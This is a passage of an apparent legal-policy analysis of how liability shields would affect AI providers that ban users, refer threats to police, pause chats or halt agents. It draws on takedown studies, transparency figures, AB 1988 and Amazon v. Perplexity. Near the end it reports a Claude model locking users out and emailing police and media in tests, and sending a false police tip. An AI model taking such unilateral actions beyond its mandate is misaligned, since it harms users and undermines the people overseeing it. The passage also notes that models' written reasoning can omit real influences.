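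The detector in this example is very good. A flag raises the chance that a user is a plotter about a thousandfold, from one in a million to about one in a thousand. False flags still far outnumber real ones because plotters are so rare.

A provider with a 1% threshold wouldn't report anybody based on this flag alone, because a flagged user has only a 0.1% chance of being guilty. A provider with both a legal shield and a duty to report, and a threshold of 0.02%, would do better to report every flagged user, including all 100,000 innocent ones, than to ignore the flags.

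Human review helps a lot, though perhaps less than people expect. If reviewers dismiss 99% of the false flags and pass on 90 of the 99 real plotters, they will refer about 1,090 people, of whom about 1,000 are innocent. Only about one referral in twelve would be right. For most referrals to be right, the reviewers would have to dismiss more than 99.9% of the false flags.

These results depend heavily on the number of plotters, which no company knows. With 1,000 plotters instead of 100, about one flag in a hundred would be right. A company also can't easily measure how many plotters its software misses, and it usually learns of a miss only after an attack, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account.

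### Bogus complaints about harmless texts

Evidence about how companies behave under legal pressure comes mostly from websites and internet hosts. Outsiders rarely see the complaints these companies receive, so some researchers have posted harmless material and then complained about it themselves.

*The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes a test by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The group posted an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli on web pages hosted by ten internet providers. The opening line gave the date, and a line at the bottom said the work was in the public domain. The group then used a Hotmail address to claim the copyright in the name of a made-up society. Under European law, a host risked liability if it knew of apparently illegal content and didn't act quickly.

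Seven of the ten providers removed the text, one of them within three hours. Another sent the complainant its customer's full address details, year of birth, phone number and private email address, though he hadn't asked for them. Of the three that left the text up, only one showed that it had looked at the page. Another distrusted the complainant's Hotmail address, and the third never dealt with the complaint.

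Formal procedures didn't help much. Two of the seven providers first required the complainant to fill in a questionnaire about the alleged infringement. He returned it with the phone number of Rotterdam's city hall and no new argument, and both providers then told the customer to remove the page within 48 hours. A law that protects AI providers for having a review procedure could have the same weakness if nobody checks that reviewers read what they receive.

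The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the group had its fictional customer ignore every message from the providers. A real customer might have objected and kept the page online. Nas also describes an earlier experiment by Oxford researchers, who used a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it within a day, while an American one first insisted that the complainant declare his good faith. The researchers stopped there, so nobody knows whether the American provider would have removed it too. The experiment also tested only one provider per country, which is too few to compare the two legal systems.

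*Intermediary Liability in India* (Dara, 2011) tested how online services responded to new rules that India issued in April 2011. Dara sent legally flawed removal requests to seven services, and six removed more than they had to, according to Index on Censorship. Some removed material that his requests hadn't mentioned. The Centre for Internet & Society ran his fellowship in partnership with Google India, according to the Centre's *Intermediary Liability in India*. Google had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but that doesn't account for how the seven services responded.

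Both experiments are small and old, and they concern complaints from strangers, whereas AI providers mostly act on flags from their own software. The experiments are most relevant to hoaxers, who could report an innocent user to an AI provider as easily as Bits of Freedom reported Multatuli.

### Copyright notices by the million

Test complaints can show that hosts obey bogus requests, but not how many real requests are bogus. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the best-known attempt to find out. It studied requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects online services from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they promptly remove material after a proper complaint.

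The researchers drew a random sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them to Google's web search, and had law graduate students check it by hand. Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. In about one request in 25, the material the sender wanted removed didn't match the copyrighted work at all, which suggests about 4.5 million such errors in the whole set. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the work or the material. One request in 14 raised a question of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.

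The results for Google's image search were much worse, with serious questions about 70% of requests. But one person had sent 53% of them, and all of hers were probably invalid. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to a little over a third. That share is still high, but the drop shows how much one determined complainer can distort an error rate.

A questionable request doesn't always lead to a wrongful removal, because Google may have refused it, or the sender may have had a good claim and described it badly. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that Google acted on 97.5% of takedown requests. If that rate held for the sample, Google granted at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable.

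Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* fairly objects that the sample consists mainly of notices to Google, so the 30% figure can't describe copyright notices in general. The title also draws attention to Google's part in funding the study, which Urban and colleagues disclosed. They said that Google had no influence on the work or the results. Their interviews with services and senders give a less alarming picture of the wider system, since most of the services received few notices and still had people review them.

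Daphne Keller, a lawyer who had worked on removals at Google, lists many similar studies in a review for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021). Some find much lower error rates. In a study of requests to remove Israeli pages from Google's search results, at least 88% of the requests that were about copyright identified clear infringements, and only 5% targeted material that was probably lawful. However, two-thirds of all the requests weren't about copyright, and most of these came from a single abusive sender.

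Keller notes that most of the studies concern copyright, where more data is available, and that many of the researchers have a particular interest in free expression. She would like to see comparable work from people harmed by online content, including studies of companies that leave unlawful material up. Without such studies, the literature contains much more evidence about wrongful removals than about failures to remove unlawful material.

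### Sex ads, hate speech and appeals in Europe

Laws outside copyright offer a closer comparison for cases involving threats and violence. In 2018, Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). It created a new crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution and removed some of Section 230's protection in trafficking cases. Within days of the vote, Craigslist closed its US personal ads section, which also carried many lawful ads. By March 2021, federal prosecutors had charged the new crime in only one case.

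Craigslist therefore reacted to possible liability long before anyone was held liable. It also dropped the whole category of ads rather than judge each one. An AI provider could similarly refuse all conversations about weapons or violent fiction. But this is one company's decision about one product, so it doesn't show how often providers remove too much.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint and threatened fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. In an essay discussed in Techdirt's *Lessons From Making Internet Companies Liable For User's Speech* (2018), Keller predicted that over-removal would become more common under such laws.

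In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the content that people reported under NetzDG, Facebook about 21% and Twitter about 11%, according to the companies' first reports. The simplest version of the prediction, that companies would delete whatever people complained about, was therefore wrong. These rates don't show whether the companies removed the right posts. They may also leave out removals that the law encouraged, because the companies could delete a post under their own rules without counting it as a NetzDG case. In 2019, German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for undercounting complaints.

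Under the EU's Digital Services Act, certified outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. This shows that a company's own review leaves many errors for an outsider to find, but the 52% can't be taken as the platforms' overall error rate. People rarely take a dispute to an outside body unless they feel strongly that they are right, and 1,800 disputes is a tiny number for three services of that size.

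### Punishing inaction is different from protecting action

Most of these laws penalize a company for leaving material up, which raises m. A Good Samaritan shield, like Section 230's blocking clause, protects a company that takes material down, which lowers a. Both should lead to more removals, but a study of the penalties doesn't measure the effect of a shield. The over-removal studies are therefore better evidence about a duty to report than about a shield for reporting.

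The Dutch providers had reason to fear leaving the text up but almost none to fear removing it. Nas points out that customers in theory had claims against a provider that wrongly removed their work, but that the law set no adequate penalty for doing so. She wanted penalties for wrongful removals and protection for providers that left disputed material online while a court considered it. A safe harbor can therefore protect providers that wait as well as those that act.

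American copyright law combines both kinds of pressure. A service can face large damages if it ignores a valid complaint. Section 512(g) also protects it from users' claims when it removes material in good faith, as long as it tells the user and puts the material back after a proper objection. This matches the last row of the table, with a low penalty for acting and a high one for doing nothing. The results of Urban and colleagues are a serious warning against giving AI providers immunity for referrals while also penalizing them heavily for silence, but they are much weaker evidence against immunity alone.

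A change in moderation after Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 could have had several causes. The statute reduced providers' liability both for removing content and for leaving it up, and terms of service also made most removals cheap to defend.

Research on the benefits of Section 230 often doesn't measure whether the blocking clause made services remove too much. NetChoice's *Don't Shoot the Message Board* (2020), for example, estimates that Section 230's broad immunity led to two to three times as much investment in American internet platforms as the EU's more limited protections would have. This is an estimate of how the whole of Section 230 affected investment, not of how the blocking clause affected removals. It may also be unreliable, because NetChoice is a trade association for internet companies and the US and EU differ in many other ways that affect investment.

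The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society summarizes. They tested a system in which a person who challenged a removal paid a deposit to an independent body. If the challenge succeeded, the person got the deposit back and the platform had to pay. Under this system, platforms had less reason to remove everything, more people challenged removals, and the number of correct decisions rose significantly.

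If making wrongful removals more expensive improves decisions, making them cheaper could plausibly worsen decisions. But the experiment added an independent judge as well as a charge, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the charge alone. Its participants also started with a reason to remove too much. A provider that currently reports too few threats could instead make better decisions when *a* falls.

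### What Anthropic's appeals can show

Anthropic has published figures on bans and appeals for four consecutive half-years. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
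| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Anthropic first reported 1.1 million bans (Anthropic, 2025), then 690,000 for the following half-year (Anthropic, 2025). Bans later rose almost eightfold in six months, from 1.45 million in late 2025 to the latest total. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled over the same six months.

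A new filter that caught more innocent people could explain both changes. But Anthropic might also have become more generous on appeal, or have closed a large batch of accounts from unsupported countries and misjudged where some of the users lived. We can't tell which from the totals, because they don't break down bans by reason.

More bans aren't evidence of better safety either. Balkinization's *Why there is no due process online* (2019) criticizes the European Commission for treating rising removal rates as a sign of progress. Likewise, 11.4 million bans could reflect more misuse, better detection or a looser standard for banning.

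The reversal figures are compatible with very different error rates. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and Anthropic had decided every appeal correctly, 42,000 of its bans, or about 0.4%, would have been mistakes. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million, or 10.6%, would have been mistakes. The second figure is almost certainly too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and someone who opened hundreds of accounts to send spam is unlikely to contest each ban.

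The first figure is probably too low. In a survey by Jon Penney that Keller describes, only 34% of 1,296 respondents said they would challenge a removal they believed was mistaken. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing. If wrongly banned Claude users appealed at that rate, and Anthropic reversed every wrongful ban they contested, there would be about 124,000 wrongful bans. But a hypothetical question about a copyright notice is a poor guide to what people do when they lose an account they pay for.

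Real users may appeal more often than Anthropic's figures suggest. In a French government survey, 58% of people whose uploads a platform had blocked had challenged the most recent decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. Both rates are far higher than Anthropic's, perhaps because the survey covered ordinary people and not the throwaway accounts that inflate a company's totals.

Anthropic also decides appeals against its own bans. Reviewers who trust the original flag may reject valid appeals, which would make the company look more accurate than it is, while lenient reviewers may restore accounts that did break the rules, which would make it look less accurate. Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous half-year. Independent reviewers could get a much better estimate by checking a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. They would also have to check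 a sample of users who kept their accounts, because dangerous people whom the company missed have no ban to appeal.

Martin might not appeal even if he had a good case. He may have used the chatbot for things he would rather not discuss with a stranger. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) warns that misuse of its complaints process, such as sending manifestly unfounded notices, may lead to further action. The warning is a reasonable defense against spam, but it might discourage a nervous user from appealing.

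### OpenAI's reports and referrals

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no overall totals for bans, appeals or reversals, so nobody can draw up the same table for ChatGPT. OpenAI does report on its restrictions in the EU, but according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company sometimes records several actions against one piece of content and counts warnings as suspensions of service. The suspension total would therefore include people who never lost access.

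Both companies publish how many child safety reports they send to NCMEC. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 and Anthropic made 15,079. OpenAI has different products and many more users, and it explains that it may file several reports about the same person or content, so its count being eight times as high doesn't necessarily mean it reports more readily. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's reports came from matches with known files, which leave less room for error than a classifier's judgment of a new image or a threat.

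Police referrals for violence are much rarer. OpenAI says it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. If anything like the illustrative 100,000 false flags reached its reviewers, they must have dismissed almost all of them. That would suggest a strict standard, but we can't tell whether it is too strict or too loose without the number of flags, users or confirmed threats.

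OpenAI volunteers information far more often than governments make emergency requests for it. It received 28 such requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous half-year it received ten and disclosed data in response to one, so it evidently doesn't hand over data whenever an agency claims an emergency. But these figures cover only government requests, and OpenAI may apply a different standard to its own suspicions.

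The referral figures include no equivalent of an appeal, and Martin may not know that the company reported him. OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As Rijo points out, the company supports this claim with news reports of two cases, one of them the disputed case of the Brazilian farmer.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymized examples and data on how well OpenAI's safeguards work. However, according to Rijo, OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

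Data on arrests and convictions would help, but they measure only imperfectly whether a referral was right. If officers speak to Martin and nothing more happens, he may have been harmless, or the visit may have stopped him. Police forces could at least record how many referrals described no crime and no credible danger when an officer first read them. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office already keeps a similar count for child abuse reports.

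## Interrupting conversations and stopping AI agents

A provider that wrongly deletes a post can restore it the next day, usually with little lost except time. Interrupting a task halfway may not be reversible. Suppose an AI agent has canceled Martin's flight, and the provider stops the agent before it books a new one. Martin is worse off than if the agent had never started, and restoring his access tomorrow won't get him a seat today. The provider also has to decide whether to undo the cancellation, finish the booking, or leave Martin to discover the problem himself.

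Software usually has to decide whether to interrupt a conversation or stop an agent within seconds, before a reviewer could read anything. The interruption can also hurt people who never agreed to the provider's terms, such as a client who was supposed to travel with Martin.

The table compares three cases. Contracts differ, so the last column gives only the usual pattern.

| What the provider stops | Harm from stopping | Harm from continuing | Likeliest claim | Usual contract terms |
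|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation with a person in crisis | The person loses the listener they chose | The chatbot may make the crisis worse | Negligence, by the user or the family | A right to suspend; limits on liability are least reliable for injury or death |
| An agent in the middle of a task | Half-finished work and missed deadlines | Fraud or damage that nobody can reverse | Breach of contract | A right to suspend; a cap on damages |
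| A business customer's access to a model | The customer's product fails for all its users | One user's misuse continues | Breach of contract | A right to suspend; no lost profits; a cap on damages |

### Whether a pause helps someone in crisis

The argument for interrupting is that a suicidal crisis often passes. A clinician interviewed in Psychiatric Times (2025) says suicidal thinking is like tunnel vision, and people in that state don't realize their feelings may become much less intense within days or even hours. A chatbot that continues the conversation during that time can do harm. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a 23-year-old Texas man during a four-hour conversation before he killed himself in July 2025.

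Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that ending a conversation abruptly can deepen a person's shame and hopelessness. Many people turn to a chatbot because they already know about crisis lines and want something else. They cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. These accounts can't show what would have happened without the app, but they are a reason to take seriously the harm of cutting a conversation off.

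Neither side has a trial comparing a chatbot that pauses a conversation with one that continues it. The research on pauses comes from crisis counseling, where a counselor is normally still there when the pause ends, while a person whose chatbot has stopped responding may be alone.

Miers and Yeh suggest a liability shield like Section 230. It would mainly protect a company that continues a conversation and is sued when the user comes to harm, so it is very different from a shield for companies that interrupt conversations.

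### California's AB 1988

In February 2026, California Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, which would have made the pause compulsory for "companion chatbots". That category can include general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, according to *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. State law already requires some chatbot platforms to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. AB 1988 would have added the pause and also covered threats against other people.

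The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026) reproduces the text as Pellerin amended it in April. The trigger was a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates, in context, an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The company running the chatbot would then have had to follow these steps:

1. After the first such statement, the chatbot warns the user that a second one within 72 hours will stop the conversation. It also gives contact details for the 988 crisis line.
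2. After a second statement within 72 hours, the chatbot stops answering immediately and tells the user that a person will review the chat.
3. A human moderator reads the statement in context, decides what to do and records the reasons. The company can't lift the pause before then.

The moderator could let the user back in, close the account or notify the authorities, depending on a policy the company had to write and publish. Martin's second message about his supervisor would have stopped the chatbot from answering him about anything, including his clients' accounts.

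Pellerin's first version set the pause at 20 minutes. The April version replaced that with human review but gave no deadline, which could matter a lot if many conversations need review. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If 10 million Californians use ChatGPT in a week, that is 15,000 people. If a third of them triggered a pause, moderators would have to read more than 700 conversations a day, and anyone waiting for review would have only the crisis line.

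The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade group for technology companies, objected that the bill prescribed procedures instead of outcomes, would catch people who weren't in crisis, and threatened users' privacy by requiring human review. The group's members would have had to pay to comply, but the privacy objection is sound. If the software had wrongly flagged Martin's novel twice, he couldn't have used the chatbot again until a stranger had read his draft. Pellerin had similar doubts about the trigger. According to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988* (2026), her office passed on feedback that the definition might be too broad, and the committee suggested narrowing it so that low-risk remarks wouldn't cause pauses.

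The bill passed its first two committees with no votes against it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026), and then passed the full Assembly. It stalled in the Senate, where a committee scheduled three hearings in June and canceled each at Pellerin's request. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), which tracks the bill, showed no action after June 26 as of its last check on July 3. The legislature's deadline for passing bills was August 31, so AB 1988 almost certainly died in the Senate. A separate bill on children's safety with companion chatbots became law, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). In Canada, Bill C-34 would require chatbots to interrupt users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone.

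### Does a required pause protect the company?

AB 1988 gave companies no immunity for pausing a conversation. A company has a good defense to a contract claim if the law required the pause, because courts rarely make anyone pay for obeying a statute. But if the software misclassified two lines of dialogue as threats, the company might have stopped Martin without any legal duty. The words "reasonably indicates" would excuse some of these mistakes. For the others, the company would be in the same position as Verizon's vendor, which had no immunity for a report it had no duty to make.

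A duty to pause can weaken existing protection. Section 230's blocking clause covers only voluntary action, so a company that paused because a statute required it to might no longer be able to use the clause. The first version of Pellerin's bill required the pause "notwithstanding any law", which would have helped a company argue that its duty overrode a user's other claims, but the April amendments removed those words.

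The bill would also have let anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus attorney's fees. The text doesn't limit this right to users, so Martin's supervisor could perhaps have sued if the chatbot had failed to pause. The company would also have had to keep a record of every crisis expression it detected, and a plaintiff's lawyer would have asked for it. Since the bill set no penalty for pausing too often, a company worried about lawsuits would have tuned its software to pause in doubtful cases.

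### Three companies that can stop the same agent

When Martin sends an agent shopping, the company that runs the agent can see the whole task. The company can let the agent finish a delicate step before stopping it. It also has a contract with Martin that covers what happens after the agent is stopped.

If another company built the agent using the provider's model, the provider sees only the requests that reach the model and stops the agent by refusing to answer the next one. The provider may not know that the agent has just canceled a flight. Its contract is with the company that built the agent, not with Martin.

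The website that the agent visits can also block it. The site's operator can see only the agent's visits and may have no contract with the agent's maker. A provider usually loses money when it halts a paying customer's agent, but a store may gain by blocking a rival's shopping agent. Unless it is drafted carefully, a safe harbor for "stopping an AI agent" could cover all three companies, which would revive the worry about anticompetitive blocking that divided the judges in *Enigma*.

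### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The main dispute over blocked agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon tried to block the assistant and demanded that Perplexity stop. When neither worked, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

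In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's password-protected systems. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold and then vacated it on August 4. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court reasoned that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, because the user's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

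Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full court (FindLaw, 2026), but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court, alleging that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon has also blocked Muse, an agent made by Meta.

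The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to let agents in. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that includes negligence. In a footnote, the court said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its own users. If those terms ban agents, a shopper who sends one might be breaking a contract.

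A provider that stops its own agent from shopping for Martin is interfering with his purchase if the shopping counts as Martin's act. If it counts as the provider's act, the provider is only declining to continue its own work, and Martin can complain only if the provider had promised to finish.

Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users, and to treat a company as the actor itself if it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line." Wilson Sonsini similarly advises companies to ask who ultimately controls what the tool does.

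This could create a new version of Prodigy's problem. A provider that watches every step and can halt any of them has a lot of control over the agent, and a court might therefore hold it responsible for the steps it allowed. The Ninth Circuit did not go that far with Perplexity, whose constant instructions to the assistant weren't enough to make the company the one accessing Amazon. A cautious provider might still monitor its agents less.

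### Cutting off a business customer

Suppose a company sells bookkeeping software that runs on a provider's model, and 3,000 firms use it. Someone at one firm uses the software to write fraudulent emails. The fraud continues while the provider waits, but if the provider suspends the software company's access, the other 2,999 firms lose their software too.

Standard business terms for online services put most of the loss on the customer. They usually let the provider suspend access when it suspects a breach of its rules or a security risk. They commonly exclude lost profits and cap other damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the software company pays $10,000 a month and the suspension costs it $500,000 in lost sales, the cap limits its claim to $120,000. The exclusion of lost profits could reduce that to almost nothing.

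Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a company can't use contract terms like these to escape responsibility for fraud or willful injury, and the state's supreme court held in 2025 that it can't cap damages for willful injury either. Large customers can also negotiate for advance notice of a suspension and time to remove the offending user. A statute that shielded every good-faith suspension could take away protections these customers had paid for.

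The 2,999 firms have even less protection. They have no contract with the provider, and American courts generally don't allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. The firms would have to seek compensation from the software company, whose terms probably limit what they can recover.

A shield would therefore add little to a provider's protection here. Better technical arrangements could do more for everyone. For example, if the software company attaches an anonymous code to each user's requests, the provider can block only the person writing the emails.

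### When the model makes the decision

Some models can now decide to stop a conversation themselves, without an employee or a separate filter. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end chats with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have interests of their own. It directed them not to end chats when a user might be at risk of harming themselves or someone else, which is when AB 1988 would have required a pause. A user whose chat Claude ended could start another immediately, so a lawsuit over it would probably be weak.

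Contacting an authority is much more serious. In tests described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes locked users out or emailed the police and the media when testers gave it access to a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing and instructions to act boldly. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police shows that models can also contact authorities outside such tests.

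The law has so far attributed a model's actions to someone other than the model. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Similarly, the first version of AB 1988 directed the chatbot to detect the crisis and begin the pause, but the amended version put those duties on the company.

The Ninth Circuit attributed the shopping to the user because the user had asked for it. That reasoning can't apply when a model reports Martin to the police against his wishes. The natural party to hold responsible is then the provider, which trained the model and gave it the means to send the report. If another company built the agent and connected it to email, that company may share the blame.

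A good-faith test is as hard to apply to an automated report as to an automated ban. If a model sends Martin's messages to the police at 3 a.m., the company could argue that it honestly trusted the model to recognize emergencies. But the federal emergency exception seems to require a belief about the particular emergency, not just general trust in the model.

Unlike a simple filter, a model can write out its reasons, which the provider might offer as evidence of good faith. Courts should treat this evidence with caution, because researchers have found that models' written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced their answers. Even an accurate account would show only why the model acted, while the legal test is what the provider believed.

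A reasonableness test works better because a court can apply it to the company's choices. The court can examine how often the model was right in testing, what the company allowed it to do alone, and whether anyone checked. AB 1988 avoided much of the difficulty by letting software start the pause but requiring a person to decide what came next.

### A payment stopped by mistake

Suppose Martin uses an AI agent to pay his clients' bills. One client, a bakery, needs to pay $60,000 to its flour supplier, which has just changed banks. The provider's software mistakes the new account number for a sign of invoice fraud and halts the agent. The supplier won't deliver until it is paid. The delay costs the bakery $9,000, and Martin spends $500 worth of his time sorting out the problem.

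Suppose the bakery recovers its $9,000 from Martin, because it had hired him to pay on time, and he then sues the provider. His contract with the provider caps damages at the $2,400 he paid for the service over the past year. The table shows who finally bears the $9,500 loss if the halt breached that contract.

| Situation (illustrative figures) | Martin bears | The provider bears |
|---|---|---|
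| No shield, and the cap holds | $7,100 | $2,400 |
| No shield, and a court sets the cap aside | $0 | $9,500 |
| Shield for good-faith halts | $9,500 | $0 |

The shield matters most when the contract gives the provider little protection. If the contract has an enforceable liability cap, the shield saves the provider at most $2,400. If the contract lets the provider halt any payment it reasonably suspects, the provider probably owes Martin nothing even without the shield.

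A shield can still change how often the provider stops payments. A wrongful halt would cost $9,500 in total, while letting a fraudulent payment through would cost the bakery $60,000. Counting everyone's losses, the provider should halt the agent when the chance of fraud exceeds $9,500 / $69,500, or about 14%. If the provider would owe a capped $2,400 for either mistake, it would halt the agent only when the chance of fraud exceeded 50%, and so would stop too few payments. With a shield, a wrongful halt might cost it only $50 for handling Martin's complaint. Its threshold would then fall to about 2%, and it would stop too many payments.

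The provider could hold the payment and message Martin to ask whether the supplier had changed banks. He could call the supplier and have an answer in ten minutes, well before the bakery ran out of flour. But if the safe harbor protects an outright halt as fully as a short hold, it gives the provider no legal reason to ask him.

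## How a limited shield could be written

How a safe harbor works in practice depends largely on its wording. For example, it could protect only a short hold on Martin's payment, or also an outright halt. A drafter has to choose which protective actions to cover, what the provider must have believed, how strong the protection is, whose claims it blocks, and what the provider must do to qualify.

### Whose lawsuits the existing proposals would stop

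People have proposed several safe harbors for AI, but most would not help a provider that Martin sues over a mistaken police report.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that opts in would undergo an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue it in tort, for example for negligence, over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

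If Martin attacked his supervisor, Ball's safe harbor would normally stop the supervisor from suing the provider. If the provider wrongly reported Martin, he could still sue, because the harm would come from the report and not from anyone's misuse of the model. The proposal therefore protects a provider from liability for failing to act against misuse, but not for mistakenly acting against a user.

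Ball compares AI to the telephone network, because victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. The comparison works for a developer that never sees what its users write, but it is much less convincing when about a dozen employees have debated a user's messages, as they did at OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Under Ball's plan, the victims' families would have to prove at least gross negligence, and their best argument would be the disputed allegation that executives overruled the investigators.

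When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of certification in state legislatures. A California bill that Fathom backed would have offered certified companies some protection from liability, but it stalled in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Since then, Virginia has ordered a study of the idea (Fathom, 2026), and Fathom has announced that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot. California's legislature has also passed a verification bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

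Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, deals with product errors rather than misuse. It would give developers immunity for errors their products make when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or accountant, uses them to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that govern its behavior, and tell professionals about its known failures. Developers would lose the immunity if they acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct.

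The bill's definition of "error" includes a product's failure to do something it presents itself as able to do. So a developer might claim immunity if a false alarm stopped its agent halfway through an accountant's tax filing. But closing an account or calling the police is the company's decision, not a product error. The bill probably doesn't cover Martin at all, because bookkeepers don't usually need a license.

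*Generative AI Meets Section 230*, Cistulli's student comment in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, proposes a good-faith provision for every company that deploys AI. Companies would have to assess risks, build safeguards and document what they did. Startups that made a sincere effort would not face undue liability for unintended harm. The provision is much broader than a shield for protective actions. It also doesn't name the claims it would stop, so a court would need more detail to apply it to Martin's case.

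Of the proposals, NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* comes closest to protecting intervention. It proposes judging providers by whether they follow their published policy in good faith, and it separates a provider's own measures from reports to the government. Providers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats after a person had reviewed them. They would have discretion over worrying messages that aren't clearly illegal, and no general duty to monitor.

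That trigger is narrow. Martin has named a man and a door, but a reviewer could still doubt that an attack is imminent. OpenAI applied a similar test in June 2025 when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and a provider following such a policy in good faith could make the same decision.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, want to protect users from providers. Researchers who test an AI system's safeguards often have to ask for things the provider forbids, which can look exactly like misuse. They ask companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, or companies could offer a transparent way to challenge a suspension. The paper's account of researchers' fears rests largely on informal discussions among the authors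 and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common such suspensions are. Even so, a statute that shielded every good-faith ban would work against this proposal.

| Proposal | Whom it protects | Would it stop Martin's suit over a false report? | Would it stop the supervisor's suit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Center on Tech Policy | Providers that follow a published policy in good faith | Possibly | Possibly |
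| Ball | Certified developers | No | Yes, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| RISE Act | Developers whose products licensed professionals use | No | No |
| Cistulli | Companies that take reasonable precautions | Unclear | Unclear |
| Longpre and colleagues | Researchers who test AI systems | No | No |

### Which actions to cover

A shield for "any action to prevent misuse" would cover too much. US providers already win nearly every suit over a closed account, so a new shield for bans would add little protection and could remove rights that some customers had negotiated. Current law gives providers much weaker protection when they make referrals or stop agents.

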